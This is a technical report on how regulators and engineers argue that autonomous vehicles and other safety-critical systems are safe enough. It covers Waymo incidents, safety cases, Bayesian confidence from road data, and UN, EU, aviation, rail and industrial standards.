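In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the recall had worked. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, and that schools had recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. NHTSA has yet to establish the causes, and one wrong answer from an assistant may not explain the other incidents. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's reply that it has received no school-bus citation since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation can lead to a citation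 only if somebody records it.

### A city without traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, though, a car sends a request to a remote assistant and waits for confirmation that it may go. From about 5 p.m., requests arrived faster than the assistants could answer. Fortune (2025) reported that some cars stopped in the middle of intersections and other drivers had to swerve around them.

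Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, counting stops for any cause, including ordinary congestion. After over 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. However, SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and that at least three Waymos obstructed emergency services, delaying one ambulance by 40 minutes.

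Waiting for advice is a safe fallback for one car at one broken traffic light. It works for a fleet only if few cars need help at the same time, and a power cut makes them all need it at once. Treating their requests as independent is the same error as multiplying the failure rates of two detectors that the same low sun can blind. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced the confirmation requests out of caution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. The assumption that few cars would need help at once no longer held for the larger fleet, so fleet growth should be on the list of changes that require revalidation.

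A shortage of staff may not be the whole explanation. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, according to The Voice of San Francisco, and 7,000 crossings over eleven hours average fewer than 11 a minute. The rate was no doubt much higher during the evening surge, and the assistants also serve other cities. Smith, speculating before Waymo had explained the event, suggested that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can make delays compound, and noticed that some stranded robotaxis were blocking others. Unblocking them in the right order requires a model of the whole fleet, which tests of a single car don't provide.

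Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. It has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, which is in effect an assumption monitor. Staff can also mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests for help.

These changes deal with power cuts, but a fleet can get stuck for other reasons. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos became stranded in heavy traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco, and some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that the company paused its service in the city again in November, when several cars caused traffic jams on flooded streets. Because a model that covers each past cause separately will miss new ones, engineers could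 instead simulate what these events have in common, which is that many cars stop at once and need help. They could then work out how many cars the assistants and recovery crews can handle before the operator has to take cars off the road.

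## Writing the safety argument

A safety case explains why the evidence is good enough to put a system into service. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires the case to be compelling, comprehensible and valid (quoted in Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, 2023). The practice began in the nuclear industry in the 1950s. *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, traces its present form to the 1990s, when researchers at the University of York and the consultancy Adelard made an explicit argument central to it. Without that argument, a reader of the test reports can't tell which risk each report deals with, or what has to be true for its result to count.

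### A case for the braking car

The argument consists of *claims*, which are statements that could be false, and reasoning steps that connect them to evidence. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) adds the *sideclaim*, a condition that must hold for a step to be sound. It also separates measurements from the conclusions drawn from them. For example, a test might measure that a detector made no late report in 95,000 encounters. Concluding that the detector reports late at most once in 32,000 encounters requires a sideclaim that the counted encounters resemble those in service.

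A small case for the braking car might look like this:

- Claim: on a dry road in daylight, at up to 20 m/s, the car hits a stationary obstacle at most once in 25,000 approaches.
  - Subclaim 1: the car stops in time if the detector reports the obstacle by 40 metres and the proof's other limits hold. Evidence: the proof.
  - Subclaim 2: the detector reports later than that at most once in 32,000 approaches. Evidence: 95,000 encounters without a late report.
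  - Subclaim 3: the speed, delay, braking or another limit fails at most once in 125,000 approaches. Evidence: brake tests, timing measurements, service records and monitors.
  - Sideclaim: the proof needs no other assumptions, and the counted encounters resemble those in service. Evidence: the hazard analysis, the search for failures and a review of ordinary drives.

Each kind of evidence can do one job well, and many weak safety cases use it for a different one.

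| Evidence | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Failures found by a search | That a claim is false, or needs another assumption | That failures are rare |
| Estimated failure rate | How much risk the modelled failures add | The risk from a failure the model omits |
| Proof | That some failures cannot happen within stated limits | That the limits hold |
| Comparison of the model with measurements | That the model is accurate enough for a stated use | That the car is safe |
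| Road data | How often assumptions fail, and a limit on the total failure rate | A very low rate before release |

### What the assumptions add to the risk

Let $H$ be a collision on a given approach, and let $A$ mean that every assumption holds on that approach. A collision happens either while the assumptions hold or while at least one of them fails, so

$$P(H) = P(H \mid A)\,P(A) + P(H \mid \neg A)\,P(\neg A) \le P(H \mid A) + P(\neg A)$$

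Because no probability is greater than one, the probability of harm is at most the probability of harm while the assumptions hold, plus the probability that they fail. If there are several assumptions, the team can add their separate failure probabilities, whether or not the failures are independent. This calculation gives the figure of one collision in 25,000 approaches in the small case.

For the proof, the first term is zero, and the limit is $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$ if we count only the detector's failures. The simulation gives $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$, which is 110 times lower, but this figure depends on a part of the curve where the team has no sightings. The proof's limit is weaker, but a team can check it by counting late reports.

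The proof's limit is not low enough to justify a release. For a car that meets an obstacle every ten miles, it allows about 320 collisions per 100 million miles, compared with 190 reported crashes for human drivers. Much of the excess comes from treating every late report as a crash. If the team had separate evidence that at most one late report in ten ends in a collision, the limit would fall to $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$ per encounter. In the earlier glare example, however, the true ratio was higher, at about one in eight.

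Doubt about the whole model works differently. A detector reports late on a few approaches, whereas a wrongly shaped curve gives the wrong rate for all of them. Nobody can count how often the curve is wrong, so the team has to express its doubt as a degree of belief. Suppose it thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the model is wrong, and that the true collision rate would then be $10^{-4}$. The expected rate is

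$$0.99 \times 2.9 \times 10^{-7} + 0.01 \times 10^{-4} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{-6}$$

The expected rate is more than four times the simulated rate, and nearly four-fifths of it comes from the 1 per cent. Even if the simulated rate fell to zero, the expected rate would still be $10^{-6}$. The assumed rate of $10^{-4}$ is not extreme, since braking at 5 m/s² instead of 8 m/s² raises the collision rate in the model to 1 in 44.

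### Combining a model with a clean record

Collisions would soon reveal a badly wrong model. If the true collision rate were $10^{-4}$ per approach, the car would have only a 5 per cent chance of completing 30,000 approaches without a collision. A collision-free run of that length would cut the 1 per cent doubt about the model to about 0.05 per cent and the expected collision rate to $3.4 \times 10^{-7}$ per approach.

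But the team doesn't know that a wrong model would mean a rate of $10^{-4}$. A lower rate would be harder to detect but less harmful. After $n$ clean approaches, the worst case is a rate of about $1/n$. With 1 per cent initial doubt, this adds at most about $0.0037/n$ to the expected rate. For 30,000 approaches that is $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$, whatever the true rate. The clean run is a hundredth as long as the run needed to show a rate of $10^{-6}$ directly, because it only has to detect a model that is badly wrong.

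*Conservative Bayesian inference* makes this kind of reasoning systematic. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts with a *prior*, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it as results arrive. Few people could justify a complete prior for a driverless car. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) starts instead with one limited belief, such as 90 per cent confidence that the death rate is no higher than the engineers' goal. Of all the priors that fit this belief, it then finds the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim.

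With no failures, the worst prior has two points. It puts the 90 per cent exactly at the goal, $\varepsilon$, and the other 10 per cent just above the limit $p$ that the team wants to claim, because clean miles are least able to rule out a car that is only slightly too dangerous. If $\theta$ is the prior confidence, the confidence after $n$ clean miles is close to

$$c = \frac{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n}}{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n} + (1-\theta)e^{-pn}}$$

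and solving for the distance gives

$$n = \frac{1}{p - \varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{c\,(1-\theta)}{(1-c)\,\theta}$$

Zhao and colleagues apply this to RAND's question of how far a fleet must drive to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers. Their goal is a car 100 times safer than human drivers. They calculate the distance for prior confidence of 10 and 90 per cent that the car meets this goal, and the other rows follow from the formula.

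| Confidence in the goal before driving | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

RAND's answer was 275 million miles. At 4 million miles a week, strong prior confidence would shorten the test from 69 weeks to 17. The danger, shown in the last row, is that someone who is already 95 per cent sure needs no road data at all. The evidence for the prior therefore deserves at least as much scrutiny as the road data. Zhao and colleagues suggest drawing this evidence from a simple safety subsystem, like the backup controllers in runtime assurance, that engineers can verify by conventional methods. They consider supporting a strong enough prior for a driverless car an unsolved problem.

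The braking team can use the same formula. Suppose its modelling justifies 90 per cent confidence that the collision rate is no higher than $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$. The team then needs about 77,000 collision-free approaches, instead of 300,000, to claim a rate below $10^{-5}$ with 95 per cent confidence. It can never use this method to claim a rate below $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$, however far the car drives, because the prior doesn't support any lower rate.

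After one death, Zhao and colleagues need 3.9 billion miles with this method to claim a limit of about 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, even with 90 per cent prior confidence. With a standard prior that treats all rates as equally likely, the same claim requires 1.15 billion. The basic method treats each mile as an independent trial. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends it to tests whose results may be related.

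Poor records can also distort the calculation. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. A log may record that the monitor failed without recording whether it allowed a dangerous manoeuvre or intervened unnecessarily. They find that even an assessor who tries to use such a log cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Recording the type of failure is hard because once the car has braked, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened, often by simulation, so some "road data" also depends on a model.

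Salako and Muhammad also describe a related method for gradual release. The operator starts with a limited deployment and cautiously calculates the chance that the system will run without failure over a fixed future period. Safe operation in that period supports a stronger prediction for the next one.

### Guidance for the argument

UL 4600 covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. Underwriters Laboratories (UL) published it in April 2020, with Philip Koopman leading its development, and issued a third edition in 2023. The standard concerns the quality of the developer's argument. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* explains that the 281-page document is not a test and does not prescribe technology. A developer can therefore rely mainly on models or mainly on road data, but has to defend the choice. The standard lists matters the safety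 case may need to address, and the scope statement in UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient".

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York, covers only the learned component. It provides reusable argument patterns and a six-stage process that produces 34 pieces of evidence to fill them. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the process to a learned pedestrian detector in an emergency braking system similar to the braking example.

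For the braking car, AMLAS would help a team argue that the detector reports by 40 metres, but the team would still have to derive that distance from a model of the whole car. The evidence for the detector would come mostly from data. In *Verification of the learned model*, York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy accepts tests in the real system, tests in a simulator or analysis of the network. It warns that the assumptions people make about the environment to build usable models are hard to verify.

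In *Assurance 2.0*, developed by Bloomfield and Rushby, the team puts more effort into attacking the argument by looking for *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. "The car hits grey vans in low sun" is a rebutting defeater, because it suggests the safety claim is false. "The team recorded nearly all its encounters in summer" is an undercutting defeater, because it weakens the evidence without showing that the car is dangerous. The team must refute each defeater, fix the problem or accept it openly as a remaining risk. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which tries the method on a case about cyber misuse, notes that the method leaves practitioners to decide how much evidence is enough.

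Bloomfield and Rushby also calculate confidence, but only after checking the logic. In one example, testing gives 95 per cent confidence in a claim and a separate analysis of the code gives 90 per cent. If the two are independent, the remaining doubts of 5 and 10 per cent multiply to 0.5 per cent, leaving 99.5 per cent confidence. If the assessor is only 90 per cent sure that they are independent, the result drops to 89.5 per cent. That is lower than the confidence from testing alone, so the calculation is clearly too pessimistic, but it shows how much the result depends on independence. For the braking car, the fitted curve and the count of late reports may come from the same drives, so multiplying the doubts would be unjustified.

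*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any of these techniques gives trustworthy results in practice, since their supporters usually offer one plausible example and no experiment. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that words can mislead too, as when officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion. But they accept that before the *Challenger* disaster, managers trusted numerical risk estimates over engineers' well-founded worries about the seals. The 1 per cent doubt in the braking example is therefore best used to see which assumption matters most, rather than as a measurement.

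### How BMW and Waymo argue

BMW's safety case for its traffic-jam system relies heavily on models. Werling and colleagues estimate the remaining risk by simulation, using experiments, field data and expert knowledge as inputs. They illustrate the benefit of modelling with a car that brakes when at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, one sensor misses no pedestrians, another misses one and the third misses two. If the sensors fail independently, the estimated chance that the car fails to brake is about $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$. Reaching the same estimate by testing the complete car would take about 100,000 successful stops, a hundred times as many encounters.

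The numbers are illustrative, and the saving shrinks if one cause can make several sensors fail at once, as low sun did with the braking car's two detectors. Werling and colleagues assume independence only as a first step, and their framework has a separate stage for analysing dependence.

Waymo has far more road data. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes a safety framework for judging each release, a safety case for documenting and challenging that framework, and crash data for checking the predictions later. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the twelve criteria for release. Six concern how the car is predicted to drive: avoiding collisions that others start, overall collision risk, getting stuck, obeying traffic rules, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, and situations that could cause severe injury. The other six cover hazard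 analysis, cybersecurity, verification of requirements, software faults, management of known risks and monitoring in service.

Waymo predicts a collision rate by combining collisions and near misses from testing and earlier operation with simulations of what would have happened in other circumstances. It then compares that rate with human drivers' rate. Before new software is released, its predicted rate therefore depends on simulation and on how well data from older versions still apply.

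When Waymo's Safety Board approves software, it also decides how many miles the fleet may drive, how to divide them between cities and how quickly to introduce the software. These limits reduce the harm a wrong prediction can cause while evidence accumulates.

Favarò and colleagues consider it impossible at present to add all the risks into one number, so senior staff combine the twelve results by judgment. Outsiders can't repeat that judgment because the paper doesn't include Waymo's targets. Favarò and colleagues want industry and regulators to agree on suitable measures first. A criterion may also miss some risks because of how it measures them. The criterion for getting stuck compares stops and strandings with target rates, for example duration in proportion to exposure. Such an average could meet its target even if the fleet had one very bad evening, as Waymo's did during the San Francisco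 blackout.

EVMagz reports that the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's safety case programme and found it in line with an industry best practice and an international standard for assurance. This finding is evidence of a sound process, but it doesn't measure how likely a crash is.

### Paperwork and confirmation bias

In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes him calling it "essentially a 'paperwork' exercise". MIT Energy Initiative's *risk management in the oil and gas industry* treats the accident as a warning about safety cases in general, because people can spend their time writing elaborate arguments and have little left for making the system safe. Haddon-Cave drew a narrower lesson, that safety cases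 should be about managing risk rather than assuming safety.

Leveson, who developed the STPA hazard analysis, has criticised safety cases for years. Her main objection is that they invite confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that an unbiased safety case is extremely difficult to produce and may be impossible.

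Regulators may share the bias. In the mailing-list discussion *NYTimes* (2014), Andrew Rae summarised Leveson's worry that a regulator who reads a persuasive case starts to think like its authors. Peter Ladkin asked in reply why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs didn't suffer badly from the same problem. The 737 MAX has since weakened his objection, because regulators certified the aircraft without correcting Boeing's mistaken assumption about pilots. Its certification also suggests that replacing safety cases with another form of approval would not remove the bias.

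Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases themselves, reject the claim that engineers write them only at the end of development, but they take the risk of confirmation bias seriously. They also concede that the evidence for the value of safety cases is poor. Hardly anyone has tested whether the money spent on safety cases would do more good elsewhere, though the same is true of most safety work.

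Waymo answers Leveson by having certified safety experts write the case independently of the people who run the tests, and another internal reviewer check it for bias. This should help, but they all work for a company that wants to release the product. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) goes further and proposes writing counterclaims and whole countercases. Someone whose job is to show that the car is unsafe has a reason to ask about low sun, people under the car and school buses. That person needs access to the simulator and the raw data, and enough authority to delay a release.

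### Questions for an assessor

An assessor who receives a claim based on a model should ask:

1. What exactly is the claim, and which roads, speeds, weather and software version does it cover?
2. Which assumptions does the result need, and how often does each one fail? "Negligible" is not an answer unless someone has measured it or can explain why it cannot happen.
3. How much of the result comes from conditions in which nobody has any measurements? How does the rate change with a different curve, or with the largest spread the data allow?
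4. If the model is wrong, how bad could the true rate be, and has the system driven far enough to expose an error of that size?
5. Where does the argument multiply probabilities, and what single event could cause both failures?
6. Did the team check the model for this particular use, with data it had not used for tuning?
7. What failures did the search find, what did the team do about each one, and could the search find a fault that someone had planted?
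8. Which evidence comes from before the last change to the software, the fleet or the operating area, and why does it still apply?
9. Who tried to prove the claim false, what access did they have, and what did the team change because of them?
10. What observation in service would make the operator restrict or stop the system, how soon would anyone notice it, and who has the authority to act?

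## What regulators accept on roads, in the air, on railways and in industrial plants

Regulators of cars, aircraft, railways and industrial plants all accept some evidence from models. They differ on whether a developer must meet a numerical target and on how far they trust a component that learned its behaviour from data.

| Sector | What the developer must show | Model-based evidence that counts | Who checks it | Position on learned components |
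|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads, under the new UN rules | No unreasonable risk, and driving at least as safe as a competent and careful person's | Simulation, if the manufacturer shows that it is credible | An approval authority or an assessor, depending on the country | Allowed, with no special requirements yet |
| Civil aircraft | Catastrophic failures rarer than one in a billion flight hours | Fault trees, simulation and formal proof | EASA in Europe, the FAA in the United States | No settled route for critical functions |
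| Railways in Europe | Control of every hazard to an accepted level | Risk models, mainly where no rule or comparable system exists | An independent assessment body, then the authority | No settled route for detecting obstacles |
| Industrial plants | A rate of dangerous failures that matches the risk | Reliability models of the hardware | An assessor, who must be more independent where the risk is higher | The main standard advises against one use and gives little guidance on others |
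| Nuclear plants | Acceptable risk under the plant's licence | Fault analysis and probabilistic risk models | The national nuclear regulator | Case by case |

### The new UN rules for driverless cars

On 24 June 2026 the UNECE's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted for two sets of rules with the same technical core. UN Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority must approve a type of vehicle before it is sold, such as Japan and the members of the EU. These countries recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) is for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes it as a non-binding template that each country can choose to adopt. Both sets of rules apply to systems that do all the driving within their ODD, from Level 3 upwards.

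In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected the framework to enter into force in about a month, but Regulation 185 will take longer. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text on 30 July, and it counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties to the agreement object. The earliest adoption date is therefore the end of January 2027.

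Under these rules, a manufacturer first needs a *safety management system*, the procedures it uses to find and control hazards from development until the last car leaves service. The draft GTR requires periodic audits by independent people inside and outside the company, according to the detailed account in Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). These audits examine how the company makes decisions. At Uber in 2018, for example, an auditor could have asked who decided that the software need not consider jaywalkers.

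The manufacturer then writes a safety case to show that the remaining risk is below the level the rules call unreasonable. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Simulation counts only if the manufacturer can show that the tools are credible and that it understands their limits, and the authority may judge whether each test environment suits its purpose. ISO/PAS 34506 offers one way to qualify a simulator, but regulators haven't finished working out how to do this. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks regulatory documents, lists credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins among the outstanding issues at a UN workshop on replacing physical tests with virtual ones in other vehicle rules.

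The authority can also run *confirmatory tests* to check the manufacturer's evidence. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an explanation of these tests that the European Commission proposed in April 2026. The assessor would choose scenarios using the description of the system, its ODD and the claims in the safety case. The tests could be virtual, and could take place inside the ODD, at its edge or outside it. A virtual test is a weak check if the assessor uses the manufacturer's simulator, because any error in the simulated tyres or sensors will affect both results. Another proposal, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would let the assessor name situations missing from the manufacturer's tests and ask for evidence on them. This would do more to expose an omitted hazard than repeating tests the car has already passed.

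After launch, the manufacturer has to monitor its cars, notify the authority promptly of critical events and report regularly on wider trends. Each car must record safety data. To help with monitoring, the European Commission has studied which measurements give early warning of danger, using records of ordinary driving that include 1,402 crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, meaning that a randomly chosen crash looked more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88 per cent of the time. Normal driving is so much more common than crashing that an alarm based on this measurement would still go off mostly at harmless moments.

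### Where the numbers are missing

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group told the World Forum that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. The driving requirements are qualitative, such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". Sidley found no objective, quantitative performance requirements in the draft. The annexes do contain numbers. An amendment proposed in May 2026, also on GlobalAutoRegs, sets a deceleration of 4 m/s² in one table and requires the car to store images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it, but neither figure limits how often the car may crash.

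The main benchmark, a "competent and careful human driver", has no numerical definition either. Under draft guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the manufacturer would explain how it determined and applied this level of driving. In comments to NHTSA, Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, called the comparison insufficient without objective criteria that both companies and the agency can use. Even for *average* drivers in San Francisco, Waymo's and the IIHS's benchmarks differ by a factor of five, and nobody keeps separate statistics for careful drivers.

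An assessor can't say whether a modelled failure rate is low enough without a target. For example, the original braking model gives one collision in 1.4 million hours if the car meets an obstacle every ten miles. Under the UN rules, an assessor has to decide whether a careful driver would collide less often, and the safety case has to include that comparison.

The UN forum is also preparing a long interpretation document, with explanations and examples beside the text of the rules. Its subjects include the credibility of simulations, the safety case and confirmatory testing, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). The document creates no new obligations, so it can show manufacturers what a good argument looks like but can't impose a pass mark. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives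 March 2027 as the date for its possible adoption. British officials have found requirements in Regulation 185 that lack instructions for assessing them, as well as instructions that don't correspond to any requirement.

Some of the vagueness in these rules is deliberate. They have to cover both a motorway system for private cars and a robotaxi in a crowded city, and a single crash rate would suit neither. A published test course would also be a poor test of a learned controller, because the developer could train the network on it. These are good reasons to avoid fixed driving tests, but a regulator could still set a maximum rate of harm and let the manufacturer choose how to show that the system meets it.

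### Learned driving and the second phase of the rules

GTR 26 doesn't require any particular technology, and a manufacturer may use a learned component for any part of the driving. Officials began work on a second phase in October 2026, and several of their papers concern gaps that learned systems or recent accidents have exposed.

Japan wants to consider special requirements for end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from perception to decision-making. Its paper expresses concern that investigators won't be able to reproduce such a system's decisions or find the cause of an accident. A British paper on remote support raises the possibility of rules for what a car must do when expected help doesn't arrive, which is what stranded Waymo's cars during the San Francisco blackout. Britain also lists unanswered questions about the *mitigated risk condition*, the UN term for a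 car's fallback state. One is what the car must do after reaching that state; Cruise's car caused its worst harm in the seconds after it first stopped.

The Netherlands has proposed that manufacturers run an AI management system covering training data, model development, testing and changes to the model. One advantage is that authorities would not need to re-approve each model update, which would suit developers who release software every few weeks. But an audit of procedures does not measure how late a detector reports an obstacle after retraining. The proposal is sound only if the procedures require the team to measure this delay again and the authority can see the results.

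### Europe, Britain, China and the United States

EU Regulation 2022/1426 came before the UN rules and is more specific. It combines performance requirements and tests with documents in which the manufacturer demonstrates that the system is free of unreasonable risk. As adopted in 2022, the regulation gives an indicative limit of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation, though manufacturers may justify a different measure. By the failure-free formula, demonstrating this limit on the road would take 30 million hours without a death, or nearly four years for a fleet driving 4 million miles a week, so manufacturers have to rely on models before approval.

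Even an indicative limit makes those models easier to judge. The braking car's collision rate of $7 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour would meet the European limit if fewer than one collision in seven killed someone, which is plausible because the modelled impacts are mostly slow. If the model had omitted a class of obstacle that the detector never recognises, the true rate would be about $2.6 \times 10^{-5}$ per hour. The car would then meet the limit only if fewer than one collision in 250 were fatal, even though it would hit the unrecognised obstacles at full speed.

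The EU originally restricted these approvals to small production runs. In March 2026 it allowed automated valet parking in unlimited numbers, a sensible place to start because the cars move slowly in a confined area. The European Transport Safety Council has criticised the draft European rules for relying too much on documents. It argues that assessors can't establish by audit whether a car obeys the traffic rules of each country it may enter, and wants them to test this on those countries' roads.

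Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission had earlier consulted on three possible standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who does not cause an accident through fault, and an average driver, which is less strict than the first. Some respondents thought all three were too low, and some said that any standard must be measurable. The draft principles will help an assessor only if they specify how to measure careful driving.

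China is preparing a mandatory national standard. Its representative told fellow regulators in January 2026 that the national rules build on the draft GTR and add more detailed provisions (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). Canada should also update its standards in the coming years, according to Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (*First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

The United States has no federal safety rule for automated driving. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA investigates defects once they are on the road, as it did with Waymo and the school buses. By law, federal vehicle standards must be specific and objective, so it is hard to turn a safety case into a standard. Sidley thinks the country will almost certainly not adopt the UN text. A country that can't adopt a GTR only has to explain why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request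 for Comment* (2026). NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and advanced test methods, and will take comments until July 2027.

If American regulators adopt safety cases, Consumer Reports wants an independent party to review them, warning that they could otherwise become "unreviewed self-attestations". It also asks for data on the miles each system drives, because a crash count means little without them. Finally, it wants crash reports to record whether a remote assistant was involved, which would have mattered in the Austin school-bus case.

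### Aircraft and the trace from requirement to code

Developers of aircraft software follow DO-178C, a standard that the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept. They break each system requirement into more detailed ones until a programmer can write code from them. They must trace every requirement to code and tests, and all code back to a requirement. Code without a requirement may do something nobody intended, so the developer has to justify it or remove it.

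In a trained network, the code that multiplies inputs by weights passes this check easily, because it is short and ordinary and an engineer can trace all of it. But the weights determine what the network does, and none of them can be traced to a requirement. A developer could therefore comply fully for the code and still not know whether the network recognises a runway in fog.

The FAA has a standard for approving equipment that uses ACAS X, even though an optimiser, rather than a person, calculated the system's table of scores. Controllers that rely on cameras are harder to validate because nobody can list every image a camera might take, whereas Jeannin and colleagues could check every value in the ACAS X table.

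Aviation regulators accept models as evidence. DO-331, a supplement to DO-178C, lets developers use simulation of a design model for some checks, and DO-333, another supplement, lets them replace some reviews and tests with formal proof. Both assume requirements precise enough to check by simulation or proof. Developers can write such requirements for a network that receives a few numbers, like the networks trained to imitate ACAS Xu, but usually not for one that has to find a runway in an image.

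EASA's approach is *learning assurance*, which moves much of the scrutiny from code to data and training. The developer specifies the operating conditions, shows that the data cover them, and gives evidence that the trained model will behave similarly on new data. In November 2025 EASA published its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI, which cover AI that assists people or works alongside them. EASA has left more independent systems for later. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been working since 2019 on a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for aviation products that contain machine learning.

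The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety separates *learned* AI, which is fixed before the aircraft flies, from *learning* AI, which changes in service. Engineers can install a learned system exactly as they tested it, but the test evidence for a learning system starts to go out of date on the first flight. The FAA plans to proceed in small steps, beginning with uses where a failure would do little harm.

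None of these documents yet gives a developer a settled way to show that a network alone meets the target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. A developer may be able to avoid this problem by adding a monitor and a backup controller. Suppose a network makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor and backup together fail to correct one mistake in a million. The rate of uncorrected mistakes is then $10^{-3} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-9}$ per hour, as long as no single cause, such as a faulty shared sensor, produces both the mistake and the failure to correct it. A developer can measure the network's error rate by flying it for a few thousand hours. Most of the remaining work is to show that the monitor and backup are reliable enough and that they fail independently of the network.

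### Trains that must see half a kilometre ahead

European railways follow EN 50126, a standard for managing safety and reliability from a system's concept to its removal from service. EU law adds a *common safety method* for judging significant changes. A railway can control each hazard by following an accepted code of practice, by showing that the new system is as safe as a comparable one already in use, or by estimating the risk explicitly. An independent body then assesses the work. In an explicit estimate, if a technical failure could lead directly to an accident with many deaths, the railway need not reduce the risk further once it has shown that the failure occurs at most once in a billion operating hours.

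Driverless metros have met rules of this kind for decades, mostly without having to detect anything on the track, because tunnels, fences and platform doors keep people away. Ordinary regional lines have level crossings and open platforms, so a driverless train there would have to detect people and objects ahead of it. The German research project safe.trAIn, led by Siemens, worked on how to argue that AI used for this detection is safe.

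A train at 120 km/h that brakes at 1 m/s² needs about 560 metres to stop, 16 times as far as the car in the braking example, and it can't steer around an obstacle. No established code of practice covers the approval of a learned detector with that range. An explicit risk estimate is difficult for the usual reason, that late sightings are rare, and the billion-hour target is better suited to a broken component than to a detector that works as designed and still misses someone.

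A comparison with human drivers looks more promising. Human drivers can't always stop in time either, so the detector's range would only need to match how far they can see in the same light and weather. The railway would first have to measure that distance.

### Industrial and nuclear plants

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, such as the automatic shutdown of a chemical reactor. It sets four *safety integrity levels* (SILs). For a system in continuous use, SIL 1 allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours and SIL 4 fewer than one in 100 million. Engineers show that the hardware meets the target by modelling how often each part fails. Software doesn't wear out, so instead of calculating its failure rate this way, they use the development techniques that the standard specifies for each level.

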